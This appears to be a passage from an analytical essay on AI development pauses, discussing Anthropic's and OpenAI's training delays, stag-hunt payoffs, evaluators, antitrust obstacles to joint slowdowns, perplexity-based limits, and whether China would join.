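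Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the later stages. 刘 reports that in August people had raised a similar suspicion about OpenAI, that a laboratory whose training run had gone badly could call the interruption a safety pause. Outsiders can't easily tell a real safety pause from an interruption with another cause. An evaluator who could see the original training schedule probably could, which is a good argument for Amodei's first step.

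### Did rivals use the gap?

If the rival premise holds for these companies, their competitors should have pulled ahead while they waited. It is too early to judge Anthropic's delay, which was still under way in early December. Constantin notes that a day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so at least one large rival was using the kind of research that Amodei wants to limit. But Google had done that work before the announcement, so it was not a response to it.

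OpenAI's rivals had longer to exploit its September pause. Two months later, Anthropic delayed its own next model, which is hardly what one would expect from the rival premise. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. No leading company has said that it sped up to take advantage of the others, but one that had would be unlikely to announce it.

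Investors did not seem to expect displacement either. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. But investors may have thought that rivals would slow down too, or that six weeks was too short to matter, so the rise is weak evidence of how much a long pause would hurt the company.

Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post thought that the delay now put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage, because OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems and Chinese companies were falling behind as they found it harder to train their models on the output of American ones. On this reading, Anthropic practised conditional restraint without an agreement, by waiting when its rivals could not race ahead.

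The same commenter defended Anthropic's refusal to halt unilaterally. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the others carrying on regardless. If OpenAI's staff made the same calculation with the names reversed, both companies would keep going because each was convinced that it was the more careful one.

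### Who should set the pace?

David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of a man whose company was winning the race. In a shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because a government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such power behind it.

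The two payoff tables differ in whether a company would profit by breaking an agreement to wait. Evaluators without penalties can be enough for companies that want to wait if the others do, but not for companies that would profit by breaking the agreement, as Karpf evidently thinks AI companies would.

Amodei partly answers the objection in his November essay. He calls for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a government power to stop a company from releasing a model, training it or using it internally. Lifland supports that power but expects bitter disputes over how to use it. Without such a law, Anthropic alone will decide in January whether it has made enough progress to resume.

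A government would also need to define "too fast." Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so its supporters promise benefits it might not bring and its opponents attack plans nobody has made. Leicht thinks that halting AI and later resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, and that adjusting the speed to how well institutions are coping is more promising. Leicht warns that politicians will rush to adopt a flawed version unless people work out the details now.

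OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed, as one possible measure, that developers agree not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), think this would help but less than other plans would, partly because developers could cheat. For example, a model trained never to use the letter "z" would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki also lists problems with the idea, including that laboratories are hard to compare and that models can improve in ways other than pretraining.

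### The law against agreeing to stop

American companies that agreed to pause together might break the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, a promise by competitors to stop developing and selling their products. Safety may not be a defence. An association of engineers once argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the act.

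A company that waits on its own runs little legal risk, because the act covers only agreements. But a conditional promise to wait becomes believable through commitment, notice to the others, inspection and consequences for cheating, and each of these is also evidence of an agreement. Felstead considers a compromise in which each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and decides when a developer must stop. This would be easier to defend in court, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

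The Associated Press reported in September 2026, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

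The subscribers may well lose, because two executives can say similar things without having agreed on anything. But the suit could do damage even if it fails. In a stag hunt, rivals need to hear from one another that they would wait if the others did, and a lawyer may now advise an executive not to say so in public. The subscribers are still right to be suspicious in principle, because companies allowed to agree to slow down for safety could use the same meetings to protect their profits.

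Felstead would prefer a law that requires every leading developer to stop when a model reaches a stated threshold. Developers who stopped to obey the law would not be conspiring, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. The law would also supply the penalty that voluntary promises lack, which would answer Karpf. Felstead wrote in June that Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon.

### Waiting without China

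An American law would not stop Chinese developers. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and criticises Amodei for implying that a slowdown at home might be enough. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

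Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He runs one of the leading developers, so his opinion partly determines whether a pause is feasible.

The stag hunt payoffs can be used to estimate when Lifland's opening move would be worthwhile. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that China will wait. Going ahead is then worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. A visible American pause is worth 1.8 if it would raise the chance to 60%, but only 1.2, slightly less than going ahead, if it would raise the chance to 40%. This calculation slightly undervalues the pause, since the United States could start again if China did not respond.

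A pause might also shrink the American lead less than it seems. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. If China progressed at half its usual speed during a six-month American pause, a nine-month lead would shrink to six months instead of three. Belrose expected work to move abroad during a pause, but foreign laboratories would also slow down to the extent that they depend on the ones that stop.

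TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China had called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic". The objection is understandable, because Amodei's essays present pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead, and propose cooperating with China on safety while continuing to limit exports to it. The Chinese government could see waiting together on those terms as agreeing to stay behind.

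This would change China's payoffs. Suppose mutual waiting is worth 1.5 to it instead of 3, while its other payoffs in the stag hunt stay the same. Going ahead while the United States waits is still worth 2, so China does better by going ahead whatever the United States does. Even sincere American promises to wait would not change that. The United States would have to make waiting more attractive, for instance by sharing some of the benefits of its AI, or make going ahead less attractive, which is one purpose of export controls.

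In his second essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could give each government some idea of what has gone wrong in the other country's laboratories, but it would not make second place more attractive to China.
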